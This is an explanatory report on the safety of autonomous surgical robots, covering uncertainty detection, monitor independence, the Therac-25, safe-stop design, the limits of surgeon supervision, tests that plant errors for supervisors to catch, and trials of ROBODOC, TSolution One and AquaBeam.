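A learned controller produces a movement even when the camera image is unlike anything in its training data. Novelty detection is meant to identify such images before the robot acts on them.

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes training several copies of a network on about 100 simulated demonstrations of needle insertion. The movements the copies propose tend to differ more when the images are unfamiliar. The software measures how much the proposals differ and compares this with normal runs. If a statistical test finds the difference abnormal, the design calls for the robot to return control to the surgeon.

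The detector responded strongly when the team placed the camera badly. But when the needle dropped at step 8, the detector did not flag it until step 30, possibly because the instrument and the practice pad hid most of the needle. When the team moved the pad before insertion, the detector often raised no alarm, which was reasonable because the training data included many pad positions and the robot adapted. It did raise an alarm when the team moved the pad with the needle already inside.

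Disagreement between copies is a sign of unfamiliarity rather than error. If the training labels confuse two ducts, every copy may confidently choose the wrong one. The alarm threshold is also difficult to set. Empleo and colleagues used a 5 percent significance level for each check. If a normal stitch took 70 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97 percent. The real figure should be lower because successive images are similar, but designers need to base the threshold on the number of false alarms per operation.

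The team also designed a barrier function to keep the needle within an egg-shaped region around the wound. The simulator could not run it live, so they applied it to a recorded movement afterwards. The novelty alarms never stopped the robot during the experiments either. Shahid and colleagues credit this system with near-zero violations in unfamiliar conditions, but the experiments don't show that.

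### Error bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. For a network that estimates the position of an artery, developers can run it on 99 patients whose true artery positions they know and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 1.2 mm, the error for the next patient will be at most 1.2 mm with a probability of at least 95 percent, and the developers can widen the forbidden zone by 1.2 mm. In general, for *n* patients and a coverage of 1 − *α*, they use the error whose position in the sorted list is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

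The method works for any network, but it assumes that the next patient comes from the same population as the earlier ones. The 95 percent is also an average over patients, so the bound could hold for 99 percent of ordinary patients but only 59 percent of the one in ten with severe inflammation. Higher coverage needs more patients with known artery positions, at least 999 for a 99.9 percent bound. Empleo and colleagues cite a method that adjusts its thresholds from feedback as it runs, but usually nobody knows the artery's true position during an operation, so there may be no feedback to use.

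### How often researchers use these methods

Shahid and colleagues reviewed research on surgical robots that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or from demonstrations. They found that formal safety guarantees, such as barrier functions, appeared in fewer than 3 percent of applied studies. They also found no report of a robot trained by reinforcement learning operating autonomously on a living person.

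The 3 percent figure is the reviewers' qualitative estimate, not a count. The denominator is also unclear, because the review gives 220 as both the number of studies it included and the total number of works it cites. Even so, the figure would have to be far too low for such guarantees to be common.

### When a second check is independent

If a robot makes one dangerous move in 1,000 operations and a separate monitor catches 95 percent of such moves, the remaining risk is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000 operations. This holds only if the monitor's misses are independent of the robot's errors. If the 95 percent comes from a test with artificial faults, the monitor may do much worse on the robot's real mistakes.

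A robot and its monitor can fail together if, for example, they use the same camera. Blood that hides the duct from the robot also hides it from the monitor. If 40 percent of dangerous moves happen in such conditions, and the monitor catches only 10 percent of those but 95 percent of the rest, it misses 39 percent overall. The remaining risk is then about one in 2,600 operations, nearly eight times the original estimate.

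Shared training data has a similar effect. The gallbladder robot SRT-H learned from organs without crossing arteries, so a monitor trained on the same organs would also have no examples of crossing arteries, even if its network had a completely different design. Shared simulators are also a problem. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) tested AI models that supervise a simulated chemical plant. A checker screened each proposed action with the same simulator the models had consulted, so, as Alhazmi acknowledges, the check was not independent.

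*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) suggests using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor to reduce shared failures. HEARO uses both CT images and an electrical probe. Near the facial nerve, the team stops after every 0.5 mm of drilling, puts the probe into the tunnel and applies small currents. The less current it takes to make the facial muscles respond, the closer the nerve is likely to be.

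In one of the 30 operations that Abari and colleagues analysed, the drill path measured 0.415 mm from the nerve on the images, just outside the 0.4 mm limit. The probe readings suggested that the path was closer, so the surgeon stopped and completed the operation by the conventional method. A later analysis showed that part of the nerve was outlined incorrectly in the plan and that the true distance was 0.290 mm. A more accurate robot would not have helped, because it would have followed the same faulty plan.

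A monitor can be independent and still miss a lot. In *Prospective Validation of Facial Nerve Monitoring to Prevent Nerve Damage*, Ansó, Dür and colleagues (2019) tested the nerve probe in sheep with the robot's other safety mechanisms switched off. The probe flagged four of seven critical points. With so few points, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 18 to 90 percent. If it were four in seven, a fully independent probe would reduce a risk of one in 1,000 to about one in 2,300, slightly worse than the 95 percent monitor with the shared camera.

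### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that it gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, killing or seriously injuring them. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, physical devices that stop the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that the designers removed many of these interlocks from the Therac-25 and relied almost entirely on software for safety.

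An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that contributed to two of the deaths, but its interlocks limited the consequences. The Therac-25's dose sensors could not replace those interlocks, because the intense beam saturated the sensors and made them indicate a low dose during an overdose.

After one accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch and claimed that its repair had made the machine 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner suspect that the figure came from combining the switch's failure probability with those of other interlocks, a calculation that left out software errors. More overdoses followed, and the eventual corrections included a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation, whatever the cause.

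A surgical robot can have similar protection, such as a motor too weak to exceed the force limit or a mechanical stop on the arm's travel. But hardware protection is not always independent of software. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson notes that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. An assessor should check whether the emergency stop cuts power to the motors directly or only sends a request to software that may have failed.

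### False stops

A sensitive monitor will also interrupt operations that were going well. If it wrongly stops 1 percent of safe operations, and a dangerous move occurs once per 1,000 operations, it would make about ten false stops and about one justified stop in every 1,000 operations. If more than about one in ten false stops injured a patient, the monitor would cause more injuries than it could prevent.

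The harm from a false stop depends on what the surgeon can do next. In the first trial of robotic ear drilling, the team switched to conventional surgery in three of nine patients, two because images showed too little clearance and one because the team could not take the images. Under the microscope, the surgeons found the drill path was clear of the facial nerve in all three. These patients lost the benefit of the smaller opening but still received a standard operation. Stopping did fairly little harm because the robot had paused about 3 mm before the critical gap and left nothing half-finished.

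### When stopping is unsafe

A robot that clips arteries can injure the patient by stopping at the wrong moment. A half-closed clip may slip off, and an artery cut before its clips are secure will bleed while the robot is stopped. Stopping can also be dangerous when the patient moves. If the bowel-stitching robot STAR stopped with its needle halfway through the tissue, the patient's next breath could pull the bowel against the needle.

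*State of the Art and Future Opportunities in MRI-Guided Robot-Assisted Surgery* describes two common responses to a failed safety check: locking the arm or letting it go limp. A robot can also combine them, for example by locking the arm but still letting someone pull the instrument out. Designers therefore need to specify a response for each stage of the task. The table gives possible specifications, which surgeons would need to review and test.

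| Moment of the fault | Danger of freezing | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Open clip approaching the artery | Small, unless the patient moves | Withdraw along the same path |
| Clip half closed | The clip slips or tears the artery | Finish closing if it is on the right vessel; otherwise hold it gently and call the surgeon |
| All clips closed, nothing cut | Very small | Wait |
| Artery partly cut between secure clips | The blades pull on the artery | Open the scissors and withdraw |
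| Needle halfway through bowel | Breathing pulls the tissue against the needle | Let the arm move with the tissue while holding the needle |

The second row shows why the main check has to come before the clip starts to close. If the monitor flags the vessel as doubtful when the clip is half closed, either finishing or letting go may cause harm. Chemical engineers use a related method called safe parking, which Alhazmi describes as moving a disturbed plant to an intermediate safe state instead of shutting it down at once. For the clipping robot, a good parking point is after all the clips have closed and before the scissors move.

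Some faults leave the robot unable to reach a parking point. *Expert consensus on robotic surgery for colorectal cancer (2015 edition)* advises staff to restart the robot after a serious fault and, if the fault recurs, to remove it and continue with keyhole or open surgery. If an artery is bleeding, there may not be time for a restart, so staff need a way to release the instruments by hand without power. Testers should cut the power at random moments, including halfway through placing a clip, and measure how long the team takes to free the instruments and control the bleeding.

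## Deciding what the supervising surgeon can usefully do

Developers of autonomous surgical robots usually promise that a surgeon will be watching. Axel Krieger, the senior author of the SRT-H gallbladder study, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the supervising surgeon "could always stop and take over" and finish by hand. Krieger's team ran the robot slowly so that people could intervene, but nobody needed to intervene in any of the eight procedures on organs from dead pigs.

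No takeover took place in those eight procedures, so they provide no evidence of how well takeovers work. For a takeover to protect a patient, the surgeon has to notice the error, stop the robot before it does harm, and still be able to complete the operation. Researchers can measure these abilities separately, and there are good reasons to doubt each one for at least some kinds of error.

### How far the tool moves before anyone reacts

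Suppose a supervisor needs 0.7 seconds to see that a movement is wrong and press the stop button. This is longer than the quarter-second in the earlier laser example because it includes time to recognise the error. A tool moving at 10 mm per second travels 7 mm in that time, and braking adds about another 0.1 mm. If the nearest vessel is 2 mm away, the tool can approach at no more than 2 / 0.7, or about 2.9 mm per second, for the supervisor to stop it in time.

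| Distance to the vessel or nerve | Highest safe speed with a 0.7-second reaction | Highest safe speed with a 2-second reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 7.1 mm/s | 2.5 mm/s |
| 2 mm | 2.9 mm/s | 1.0 mm/s |
| 0.4 mm | 0.6 mm/s | 0.2 mm/s |

The 0.7-second column is for a supervisor who is already looking at the right spot with a hand on the button. Two seconds is more realistic for someone who has glanced at another screen. The bottom row matches the HEARO ear drill, which may pass 0.4 mm from the facial nerve.

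Some actions are over before a person can respond. A laser firing 500 pulses a second delivers 350 in 0.7 seconds. The needle of STAR, the bowel-stitching robot, takes half a second to pass through the tissue, so an operator who sees it fire in the wrong place cannot stop it. Asking the operator to approve each firing, as STAR's developers did in living pigs, lets the operator decide before the needle moves.

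A surgeon needs more time to take over from a robot than to stop it. In *Ironies of Automation*, an analysis of industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once has only minimal information. A surgeon who has followed the whole operation is better prepared than one who comes in from the next room. Bainbridge concluded that failures developing within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

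### What people miss when they monitor

Bainbridge also cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on a display. That finding may not apply directly to surgery, because there is plenty to see during an operation, and clipping and cutting the two tubes takes only minutes. A surgeon is more likely to form a habit of trusting the robot after several hundred operations that go well than to lose concentration during one of them.

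Researchers call this habit complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, it affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the machine is highly reliable. In one experiment it cites, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people performing the task by hand. In a talk at NASA, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) said that the more automation does, the worse the damage when it fails.

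An assessor therefore can't assume that supervisors will catch the same share of errors after the robot improves. Suppose an early version makes a dangerous move in one operation in 20 and surgeons catch 90 percent of these, which leaves an uncaught dangerous move in one operation in 200. A later version makes such a move once in 1,000 operations, but surgeons who have come to trust it catch only half, which leaves one in 2,000. The robot's own error rate has fallen fiftyfold, but the rate of uncaught errors has fallen only tenfold.

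Familiarity can also change when people step in. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised a mobile robot that ran into trouble. Novices reacted to clear signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall, while people who knew the robot gave it more time to recover. SRT-H corrects many of its own mistakes, so its supervisors would probably learn to wait too, which is dangerous when a clip is a second from closing on the wrong duct.

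Even an attentive surgeon may accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it, a tendency known as automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of it, 11 of them in healthcare. Bond and colleagues had 30 doctors read electrocardiograms with automated diagnoses. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85 to 42 percent among doctors training in cardiology and from 86 to 27 percent among the others. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists computer-generated scores for mammograms. Wrong scores cut accuracy from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

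The mammogram figures compare readers' scores after wrong advice with their scores after correct advice. Correct advice may have raised scores, so the figures probably overstate how much worse readers did with wrong advice than they would have done alone. Romeo and Conti also found studies with no automation bias, in which people mainly followed advice that matched what they already believed. None of this evidence comes from surgery. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, notes that the controlled experiments in imaging come from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology, and that no comparable experiment has given ultrasound operators deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning. A surgeon watching moving instruments has less time than someone reading an X-ray, but also sees how the tissue responds.

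Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even when the supervisor is paying full attention. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. If the computer decides faster and weighs more information than the person can, the person cannot follow each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Half-millimetre milling errors are an example, because a fully alert surgeon with no automation bias would still miss them.

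### Whether surgeons lose the skill to take over

Physical skills fade without practice, and people usually take over when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that they then need more skill than average, although months of watching may have left them with less.

The best-known medical evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out polyps. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones.

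The centres kept using the software on some days but not others, so the study measured how doctors worked on their days without it. The comparison was retrospective, and the later patients were slightly younger and included more men. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences. However, Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

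A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did remove the software. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the software's use. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm fell from 28.3 percent before to 27.2 percent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, which was not a significant change after adjustment. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a true fall to about 23 percent, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. An editorial on a separate study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes the evidence as reassuring.

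The case that doctors lose skill at finding polyps when they use detection software looks weaker than it did in 2025. The loss could be greater in surgery, because a doctor using the software still steers the endoscope and examines the bowel, whereas a surgeon supervising a clipping robot stops placing clips. Today's supervisors learned to operate by hand, but Bainbridge worried about the next generation, who would monitor a process they had never controlled. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or practice on a simulator. A hospital could reserve a share of its gallbladder operations for surgeons to do themselves.

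### Jobs a supervisor can still do

A supervising surgeon is most useful when they have time to decide, can see what they are judging, and can act on the decision safely. Several parts of a robotic operation meet these conditions, though a surgeon can still make mistakes in any of those parts.

| Job | How it can fail | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the patient, plan and registration | The team reads out the checklist without looking, or checks the registration with the trackers that caused the error | Touch a landmark that the registration did not use and measure how far off it is |
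| Judge whether the case lies within the operating domain | The surgeon finds severe inflammation but continues because the robot is ready | Written limits, with a set moment to apply them after the first look inside |
| Approve the next step | Approval becomes a reflex | Ask only before irreversible steps, and have the surgeon choose first |
| Respond to the monitor's warnings | The surgeon ignores them after many false alarms, or takes silence as proof of safety | A low false-alarm rate, and a clear signal when the monitor itself stops working |
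| Control bleeding and convert to manual surgery | The surgeon is out of practice, or the instruments are not in the room | Regular manual operating and drills with the whole team |
| Inspect the result | Neat work hides an error in the wrong place | Measure with an instrument that the robot did not use |

Approval needs the most careful design. STAR placed between 17 and 24 stitches in each pig, and an operator asked to approve each one may well be pressing the button out of habit by the twentieth request. A clipping robot could request approval only before the first clip on each tube and before each cut, or four times per operation.

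The surgeon should mark the cystic duct on the screen before the robot shows its target, and the robot should stop if its target differs from the surgeon's mark. In experiments that Romeo and Conti review, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to commit to their own answer before seeing the computer's, or had to wait or ask for it. They also liked these systems less because using them took more effort. Explanations were less useful, since highlighting the suspicious area of a mammogram helped radiologists only when the software was right. However, other experiments found that people who decide first may cling to a wrong answer.

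Agreement between the surgeon and the robot is also weak evidence if both rely on the same picture, because the visual illusion behind most bile duct injuries could fool a supervisor as easily as an operating surgeon. An X-ray with dye in the ducts would be a more independent check.

A robot can also signal when it needs help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) contrasts this with leaving the supervisor to decide when to step in, which requires watching continuously and predicting what the robot will do next. Requests from the robot remove much of that burden, but only if it detects problems in time. In the simulated suturing experiment by Empleo and colleagues, the detector took 22 steps to react to a dropped needle. Until tests show that the warnings are reliable, a supervisor who watches only for them is relying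 on unproven software to detect errors.

Conversion to manual surgery depends on the whole team. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that surgeons at the console of a teleoperated robot cannot clearly see the table, the patient or their colleagues, and that bedside staff can lose focus when the robot leaves them less to do. An autonomous robot could make both problems worse. Krieger suggested in the interview that a surgeon who is tired late in the day could watch the robot do part of the operation and intervene if necessary. This would save the surgeon effort in an ordinary case, but if something went wrong, the tired surgeon would have to take over at the hardest moment. A hospital that uses the robot this way should have a rested surgeon nearby.

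### Testing supervision with planted errors

If a safety argument relies on the surgeon catching errors, the assessor should test the surgeon as well as the robot. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to AI in drug development, treating human review as a safety control that needs its own validation. Most research on surgical robots doesn't measure whether surgeons catch errors. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist surgeons autonomously. About 70 percent concerned moving the camera, and the outcomes were mostly workload, time and satisfaction, which can all be good even if the supervising surgeon misses every serious mistake.

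Testers can directly measure how well surgeons supervise the robot by planting errors in simulated operations. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends training doctors with simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice, and the same method can be used for testing. Testers could shift the registration by 3 mm, aim the clip at the wrong duct, present a patient outside the operating domain, or switch off the monitor without a warning. The participants should be typical of the surgeons who will use the robot, and should not know which operations contain an error.

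For each error, the testers should record whether the surgeon noticed it, whether the robot stopped before causing harm, and whether the surgeon then finished safely by hand. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the doctor's first decision, the machine's result and the final decision, which would also be useful where a surgeon approves a robot's target. These records would directly show automation bias, as when a surgeon first marks the right duct and then accepts the robot's wrong one.

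The pass mark should follow from the risk the surgeon is supposed to remove. Suppose a robot tries to clip the wrong duct once in 200 operations, and its developers want the wrong duct to be clipped no more than once in 1,000. Supervisors then have to stop at least 80 percent of the attempts. The testers recruit 60 surgeons and give each ten simulated operations, one of which contains a wrong-duct attempt.

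If surgeons stopped only 80 percent of attempts, the chance of six or fewer misses in 60 would be about 3 percent. Stopping at least 54 of 60 therefore shows with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 80 percent. The test is demanding, because a group that truly stops 90 percent of attempts would pass only 61 percent of the time, while one that stops 95 percent would pass 97 percent of the time.

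Now suppose 57 of the 60 surgeons notice the error, but only 45 stop the robot before the clip closes. The developers could truthfully report that surgeons detected 95 percent of errors. But surgeons stopped only 75 percent in time, so the estimated risk is 0.005 × 0.25, or one in 800, and the system fails. If surgeons also stop the robot in 16 of the other 540 operations, which contain no error, that is about 30 needless stops per 1,000 operations, compared with five real attempts on the wrong duct.

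Each surgeon should face only one planted error, because after the first they will look for another. Even so, one error in ten operations is 20 times the rate in this example, and the surgeons know they are in a test, so they will probably do better than in daily work. If they caught only half of the errors in practice, the risk would be one in 400. Testers can reduce the problem by spreading the simulated operations over several weeks among the surgeons' normal work. They should not plant errors in real operations. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising the failure rate of a working system, because the operators would stop trusting it.

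Simulators can't include faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended training people in general strategies rather than specific responses. A test could include some faults that never appeared in training, and could have the surgeon repeat the manual takeover after six months of only supervising.

### Whether to keep a person in charge

One reason to keep a surgeon in charge is that people can deal with situations the designers did not foresee. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the variability of human behaviour, which engineers often try to remove, is an "indispensable asset". In the HEARO operation where the images and the nerve probe gave conflicting results, the surgeon was right to stop. The surgeon could do this because the drill had already paused, they had two sources of evidence to compare, and conventional surgery was available.

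Accountability is another reason. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, define meaningful human control as understanding, the ability to intervene, and traceable responsibility. They want AI in surgical robots only to support people, who make the final decision. A surgeon can meet that standard when approving a plan or a target, but nobody can meet it for a single laser pulse.

Patients may also refuse an operation with no surgeon in charge. In 1983, Bainbridge expected the public to reject high-risk systems without a human component, although that was an opinion about industry rather than a finding about patients. If patients agree to robotic surgery because a surgeon is watching, they should know which errors the surgeon can stop.

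Critics of nominal oversight can reply that a surgeon given an impossible task makes nobody safer and is convenient to blame. Some evidence supports them. Romeo and Conti describe a study of recruitment software in which telling people that the AI could make mistakes led them to check it more thoroughly, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* associates negligence with operators who follow a machine without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence. By that standard, it would be hard to fault a surgeon for missing a half-millimetre error that only the robot's sensors could detect.

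These criticisms are convincing where the surgeon lacks the time or information to act, but they don't justify removing the surgeon, who still has to choose suitable patients, approve the plan and control bleeding. Whatever oversight the law requires, the safety calculation should use the rate at which surgeons catch each kind of error in tests. That rate might be 75 percent for a clip aimed at the wrong duct, but it should be zero for half-millimetre milling errors, so the robot's design and independent measurements have to control all of that risk.

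## Running trials in patients

Bench tests and planted errors can show that a robot does what its designers intended, but only a trial can show whether that benefits patients. In the best-documented case, an autonomous robot fitted hip implants more accurately than surgeons did, but its patients' new hips dislocated nearly five times as often.

Discovering this took a randomised trial with two years of follow-up. Developers have to work up to a trial like that, because nobody should assign 74 people to a machine that has never operated on a person.

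### From the first patient to the registry

The usual guide is the IDEAL framework, named after its stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. It was published in 2009 and updated in 2019, according to *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation*. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* reports that surgeons often adopted new operations haphazardly, whereas new drugs already had a clear path through testing.

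| Stage | Patients | What the team should learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Whether the device works in simulation, on the bench and in animals |
| 1, Idea | Fewer than ten, highly selected | Whether the operation is possible in a person |
| 2a, Development | A few, selected, in a single group | Which changes the device still needs before it is stable |
| 2b, Exploration | More, at several centres | Which patients to treat, what to measure and how fast teams learn |
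| 3, Assessment | Usually a randomised trial | Whether patients do better than with standard treatment |
| 4, Long-term study | Everyone treated, through a registry | Whether late or rare harms appear |

Under the framework, surgeons should also tell the hospital before the first operation, report failures as well as successes in an open register, and register a protocol before stage 2a begins, according to *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation*.

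A version for surgical robots followed in 2024. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes its sequence for robots that contain AI. Developers first examine the AI separately, then test it in simulators, and only then try the robot on its first patients. *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (IDEAL Collaboration, 2024) argues that growing autonomy makes today's static evaluation methods redundant, so evaluation will have to be continuous. That goes too far for randomised trials, which still work if the developers freeze the software. But the result applies to the frozen version, and a later update may need new evidence.

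The number of patients is also a poor guide to how mature a learned system is. *From scanner to scalpel*, a 2026 proposal for AI in radiology and neurosurgery, notes that an algorithm can learn from millions of past cases and still have no evidence from live use. It recognises an intermediate step, silent testing, in which the software runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. A clipping robot's software could run during several hundred ordinary gallbladder operations and record where it would have placed each clip, and the team could compare these positions with the surgeons' clips without putting anyone at risk. Silent testing can't show how the robot would respond to the view its own movements create, because a surgeon is moving the tissue.

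Researchers often apply the stages loosely. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* found a study labelled stage 1 with 37 patients, and another whose first three patients were labelled stage 2a. An assessor should therefore judge a study by what the team did, not by its label. Autonomy has reached patients slowly. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* found 129 studies up to May 2022, all at stage 0.

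### ROBODOC and the hip

By the early 2000s, robotic hip replacement was common in Europe. Its supporters expected a more precisely milled cavity to fit the implant better and benefit patients, but no prospective study had shown this. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, randomly assigned 154 patients to receive the same type of implant either by hand or with the ROBODOC robot.

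| Measure | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Converted to manual surgery because the system failed | 13 | Not applicable |
| Average operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average tilt of the implant in the thigh bone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Patients with a dislocation | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Repeat operations for dislocation or severe limping | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

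The robot was better on both measures of geometry. The improvement in leg length averaged almost 8 millimetres, which some patients might notice. Patients in the robotic group also scored better on one clinical scale at six months and on two at twelve months, but by 24 months the groups did not differ on any of the three scales. A trial that stopped after a year and looked only at these scores would have favoured the robot.

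Honl and colleagues believe that muscle damage caused the extra dislocations, and they are probably right. In every repeat operation, the surgeons found that the tendon of the gluteus medius had ruptured. This muscle runs from the pelvis to the top of the thigh bone and keeps the pelvis level when a person stands on one leg. If its tendon tears, the patient limps and the joint loses some of its support.

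The tendon attaches close to where the cutter enters the bone. ROBODOC's plan specified the shape of the cavity, so the robot could follow the plan perfectly while the muscle beside the cavity was damaged. The trial can't show whether the damage came from the cutter or from surgeons making room for the cutter. Either way, measuring the cavity would not have revealed it.

The analysis also excluded the 13 converted patients from the robotic group's counts of dislocations and repeat operations. If none of them had a dislocation, the robotic group's dislocation rate would fall from 18 to 15 percent, still about four times the manual group's rate. The omission hardly changes the conclusion of this trial, but in another it could hide a serious problem, because the patients in whom a robot fails may be the ones it harms. A trial should count every patient in the group they were assigned to.

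### TSolution One and the knee

The US trial of ROBODOC's successor for knee replacement had no manual-surgery group. Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019) reproduces the summary that the manufacturer, THINK Surgical, gave the FDA. Eight surgeons at six hospitals used the robot to operate on 115 patients. The trial excluded people with earlier open surgery on the same knee or with severe deformity.

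The main measure was whether the leg's alignment three months after surgery was within 3° of the plan. In 15 patients, or 13 percent, it was off by more than that. The company compared this with a malalignment rate of 32 percent in a review of 1,376 conventional operations, and concluded that the robot had reduced malalignment by 59 percent.

But the 32 percent refers to legs more than 3° from a straight, neutral axis, while the robot's 13 percent refers to legs more than 3° from the surgeon's plan. If a surgeon deliberately left a bow-legged patient's leg 4° from neutral, it would count as a failure in the first figure but could count as a success in the second. The older operations also involved different surgeons and patients. The robot probably accounts for some of the difference, but the trial can't show how much.

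Even if we accept the comparator, the result fell short of the trial's target. THINK Surgical had designed the study to show that the robot could halve the malalignment rate, to 16 percent. Its analysis gave a 95.8 percent probability that the robot reduced the rate by at least 37 percent, to about 20 percent or less. With no prior assumption about the rate, the probability that the true rate was below 16 percent is just under 80 percent.

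Published accounts usually give a malalignment rate of 11.2 percent, which covers only the 107 patients whose treatment followed the protocol. Three of the eight excluded patients were also malaligned, so the rate for all 115 was 13.0 percent. The higher rate is the better guide to what a new patient can expect.

The safety result is stronger. None of the 115 patients had any of seven complications that together would be expected in 7.6 percent of patients. If the true rate were 7.6 percent, only about one in 9,000 trials of this size would have no cases. But the seven did not cover everything that went wrong. Three patients had serious stiffness that Innolitics lists as related to the device, and doctors had to bend the patients' knees under anaesthetic. In another patient, the team left two of the robot's tracking markers in the bone, though this caused no lasting harm.

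Randomised trials confirm that robotic knee replacement gives better alignment than conventional surgery. *Robotic-assisted versus conventional total knee arthroplasty* pooled these trials and, in the three that reported complications, found no significant difference after three to ten years. The odds of a complication were 24 percent lower with a robot, but the data are compatible with anything from a 58 percent reduction to a 40 percent increase. In the longest comparison of an active robot, reported in 2020, the Korean surgeon Young-Hoo Kim and colleagues randomly assigned patients to ROBODOC or conventional surgery. After at least ten years, they found no difference in function or in how long the implants lasted.

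One explanation is that poor alignment rarely causes a knee replacement to fail. Indelli, Salvi and Petralia (2023), in *Alignment options and robotics in total knee arthroplasty (TKA)*, attribute failure mainly to infection and instability. Cutting bone more accurately does not prevent infection and only partly affects instability. More accurate cuts may still help particular patients, but to show this, a trial would have to measure something those patients can feel.

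### The waterjet trial

The WATER trial of AquaBeam, the waterjet prostate robot, shows that a blinded comparison is possible when a machine removes the tissue. Gilling, Barber and colleagues published it in 2018. They treated 181 men with enlarged prostates. About two thirds had the waterjet operation, and the rest had the standard one, in which a surgeon cuts the tissue away with an electrically heated loop. Neither the men nor the staff who assessed them afterwards knew which operation each man had received.

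The trial's main end point for benefit was the change in urinary symptoms after six months. Symptoms improved by 16.9 points on a 35-point scale with the waterjet and by 15.1 with the loop, which met the trial's aim of showing that the robot was no worse. The main end point for harm was the share of patients with a qualifying complication at three months, which was 26 percent in the waterjet group and 42 percent in the loop group. Much of that gap came from lasting minor effects, especially loss of ejaculation, which affected 10 percent of sexually active men after the waterjet and 36 percent after the loop. After five years, symptoms were still better by 15.1 points in the waterjet group and 13.2 in the loop group.

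Patients notice these outcomes, so WATER is more useful than a trial of whether the jet followed its outline. Cutting took about 4 minutes with the waterjet and 27 with the loop, but the whole operations took similar times, 33 and 36 minutes, because the robotic one needs imaging, planning and setting up.

Bleeding is the waterjet's main weakness because water, unlike a hot loop, doesn't seal blood vessels as it cuts. In WATER II, which had no comparison group, six of the 101 men with larger prostates needed a blood transfusion before leaving hospital. Surgeons have since added a step to seal bleeding points by hand. This changes the safety of the operation but not what the robot does, so an assessor comparing bleeding rates should check how the surgeons controlled bleeding in each study.

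### Newer robots at the earlier stages

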